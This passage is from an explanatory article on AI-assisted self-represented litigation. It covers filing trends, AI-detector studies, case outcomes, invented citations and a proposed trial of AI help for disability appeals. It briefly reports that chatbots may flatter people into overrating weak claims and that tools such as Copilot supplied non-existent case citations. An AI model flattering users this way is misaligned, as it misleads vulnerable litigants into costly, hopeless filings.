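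The same is true of the error rates in Sargeant's review, many of which come from GPT-4 and older models. Findings about users may stay valid longer. Margaret Hagan asked 15 Americans to use Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, to deal with a fictional eviction notice. Their average trust in it rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6, and they did not notice its mistakes. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but people used to correct answers may be even less likely to notice a wrong one.

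Some sellers have advertised good results without testing for them. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that DoNotPay never tested whether its "robot lawyer" performed as well as a human lawyer, and employed no lawyers to check. The commission's 2025 order required DoNotPay to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and barred it from claiming without evidence that its service works like a real lawyer.

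### More lawsuits without lawyers

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that for nearly two decades, about 11 per cent of federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, involved someone without a lawyer. In the 2025 financial year the share was 16.8 per cent. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Nearly all the growth came from people bringing cases rather than defending them. It was concentrated in fields such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the early work is writing a clear account of what happened, while patent and securities cases hardly changed.

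Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar rise in federal court records, except in Social Security cases, where the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer fell by 2.3 percentage points. Lawyers already take many of these cases for a share of the back payments, and the plaintiff has to find a legal error in an existing record, which is harder than describing what happened. Neither study covers hearings inside the agency, where the warehouse worker's appeal would be heard.

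Both studies also looked for signs of AI in complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit.

| | Shah and Levy | Cohen-Sasson |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints examined | 1,600, with 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026, including lawyers' complaints | 12,842 from 2018 to 2025, all by people without lawyers, in two broad fields |
| How they looked for AI | Pangram, a commercial AI detector | A score based on even sentence lengths, words AI systems overuse, and varied vocabulary |
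| Share flagged | 1 per cent in 2023, rising to 18 per cent in early 2026 | 13.9 per cent of complaints not written on a court form, after subtracting the rate before ChatGPT |
| False alarms | 1 in 800 complaints from before 2023 | Some, since the score also flagged complaints written before ChatGPT |
| What they probably missed | Many self-represented people, whose complaints are scarce in the archive | AI used for research, translation or light editing |

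The 18 per cent includes lawyers' complaints, so it is not the share of self-represented people who use AI. It is based on 36 flagged documents out of 200, so the true share in the archive could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 24 per cent. Cohen-Sasson's figure covers only self-represented people, but it also depends on the threshold used. A looser threshold gives 15.4 per cent and a stricter one 10.3.

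Pangram seems more likely to miss AI writing than to flag human writing as AI. In *SnapJudge* (2026), it caught only about a third of AI-written mathematical proofs when given text extracted from PDFs. It may do better on legal prose, but court complaints are also PDFs. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that Pangram's documentation warns of extraction errors and excludes AI translations from the detector's intended uses. Pangram's result for a complaint that someone wrote in Spanish and translated with AI would therefore mean little.

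### Did AI cause the rise?

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers two other explanations. Households have fallen deeper into debt, and federal agencies have cut back their enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, leaving people to sue for themselves.

Debt doesn't explain the figures well, because people who fall behind on their debts are usually defendants, and the number of defendants without a lawyer fell slightly. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs who had their court fees waived fell from 42.3 per cent before ChatGPT's release to 35.9 per cent after it, which suggests that poverty wasn't what stopped more plaintiffs from hiring lawyers. The retreat of federal enforcement may well have added to the jump in 2025, but it can't explain why the self-represented share had already reached 14.5 per cent in 2024.

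Georgetown Law's critique also questions the reliability of AI detectors, which have wrongly flagged people writing in a second language. Shah and Levy found only one false alarm in 800 complaints. That is good evidence for complaints in general, but lawyers probably wrote most of the 800, so it is weaker evidence for people writing in a second language. AI probably caused a good part of the rise, but neither study can prove it because ChatGPT became available everywhere at once, leaving no courts without it for comparison.

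### What happened to the cases

Plaintiffs without lawyers did badly in federal court long before AI, losing 96 per cent of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to research cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

Shah and Levy found that outcomes changed little after ChatGPT's release. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60 per cent before the release and 63 per cent afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20 per cent to 23 per cent, and outright wins stayed below 1 per cent.

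Cohen-Sasson found that recent complaints with signs of AI did worse than those without. Judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of the flagged complaints, against 53.6 per cent of the others, and more of the flagged ones ended before the defendant replied. The flagged complaints also contained about a third more legal citations per page of text. Too few cases in the studies reached a clear judgment to compare win rates reliably. Plaintiffs won three of the 47 flagged cases that did, and 28 of the 333 others.

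Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI systems may add legal polish without the facts a judge needs, make weak claims easier to file, or flatter people into thinking their claims are strong. The data cannot separate these explanations. The comparison is also weaker evidence against AI help than it looks, because the unflagged group must include people who used AI carefully and rewrote its drafts. People who paste a chatbot's draft straight into a complaint may be careless about other things too. However, the people who filed flagged complaints are not mainly serial litigants, since 79 per cent of those complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70 per cent of the others.

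### The cost to courts and opponents

A court's docket lists every filing, order and hearing in a case. The average self-represented case produced 16.9 entries in its first 180 days before ChatGPT, and 23.3 by the spring of 2025. Because there were also more cases, the total for each court rose by 158 per cent. Entries also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5, in cases where both sides had lawyers. Cases are not taking longer to finish, so the courts have coped so far, but nobody has measured whether judges now give each case less attention.

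Employers face some of the same pressure. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that self-represented employment lawsuits rose by 49 per cent in 2025, according to a count by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that acts for employers. Few of these lawsuits will cost as much as Nippon Life's dispute with Graciela Dela Torre, but an employer has to pay a lawyer to answer even a hopeless claim.

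There is less evidence from Britain. Lord Briggs, a Supreme Court judge, warned in May 2026 of a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims, but Sargeant found no systematic data showing that AI had increased their number. Australia's Fair Work Commission has received a record number of dismissal claims and attributes the increase to AI tools.

Invented citations are a smaller burden. By April 2026, British courts had identified at least 37 cases in which people without lawyers had used AI to prepare documents and cited authorities that did not exist. In *D (A Child)* (2025), a mother representing herself in the Court of Appeal had used AI to help with her written argument, and some of its citations were wrong. The court found her use of AI understandable and accepted that she had not meant to mislead anyone, but it said that everyone, with or without a lawyer, must make sure the cases they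 cite are real and support the argument, because the other side and the court spend time and money checking them.

In a 2025 case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, where most people have no lawyer, a couple in a dispute over their flat cited ten decisions and said they got them from a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot. Nine of the ten did not appear to exist.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) explains that people without lawyers have no access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that an AI system can make up a case. Fines come too late to help them, but a court could run every citation through a database when a document arrives and send the litigant a list of the ones it can't find. This check would not catch a real case cited for something it never decided. Catching that error takes a human reader or a much better tool.

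### Are the extra claims worth it?

MLex's headline *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* summarizes both American studies, but it is a little unfair. If the number of cases doubles and the success rate stays the same, twice as many people succeed.

Before ChatGPT, about 390 self-represented cases a quarter settled within 180 days and judges dismissed about 1,200, according to Shah and Levy's figures. By spring 2025, there were about 900 settlements and 2,500 dismissals a quarter. That works out to roughly two and a half extra dismissals for each extra settlement. The old ratio was about three to one, so by this measure the new cases are no weaker than the old ones.

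Whether that is worthwhile depends on why the defendants settled. Some settlements probably compensated people for real wrongs they would otherwise have put up with. In others, the defendant may have paid a small sum because fighting would have cost more. Dismissals are just as hard to interpret, since a person with a good claim can lose it by describing it badly. Cohen-Sasson also sees some value in being heard, even for people who lose, though defendants who had to pay to respond might disagree.

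The balance of benefits and burdens from AI help is probably better in disability appeals, where no opponent has to pay for a defence. A person who is entitled to benefits but gives up after a refusal can lose years of income. Unfounded appeals still take up hearing time that other people are waiting for, so the agency would need to know how many of the extra appeals brought with AI help deserved to succeed.

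### What a decisive trial would measure

Researchers could test whether AI help improves outcomes by running a trial with people who have just been refused disability benefits. They should recruit participants before those people decide whether to appeal. A trial of people who had already appealed would miss what seems to have been AI's main effect in the federal courts, which is to bring in people who would otherwise not have gone to court.

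The researchers would offer each person one of four kinds of help, chosen at random:

- the agency's usual letter and website
- an AI helper with no lawyer involved
- the same AI helper, with a trained professional checking its work
- a human lay advocate who specialises in disability appeals

The main result should be how many people who qualify for benefits get them, and how many who don't qualify avoid a pointless appeal. A simple win rate would not show this, because a helper could raise it by discouraging everyone with a difficult case. Independent assessors would have to review the medical evidence without knowing what help each person had received. Researchers should also count missed deadlines, false statements, months of back payments given up, and hours spent by claimants, agency staff and judges.

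If about half of claimants normally succeed, the trial would need roughly 1,600 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, or about 400 in each for a difference of ten. Many people in the first group would ask ChatGPT anyway, much as claimants in the unemployment trial found other representatives. Researchers can't prevent that, but they should ask what help people used, since using free chatbots is now part of what people do when they aren't offered better help.

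The trial could not test an AI agent that represents people at real hearings, because Social Security would refuse to appoint it. Supporters of that role would have to start with simulated hearings, where nobody would lose benefits if an agent exceeded its authority.

An appeal can take more than a year, and the AI system would be out of date by the end, so the provider should be free to update it as long as the researchers record which version each person used. They should also report results separately for people who rarely use computers, who speak little English or who are too ill to concentrate for long. Otherwise, a good average could come entirely from confident users who would have managed fairly well alone.
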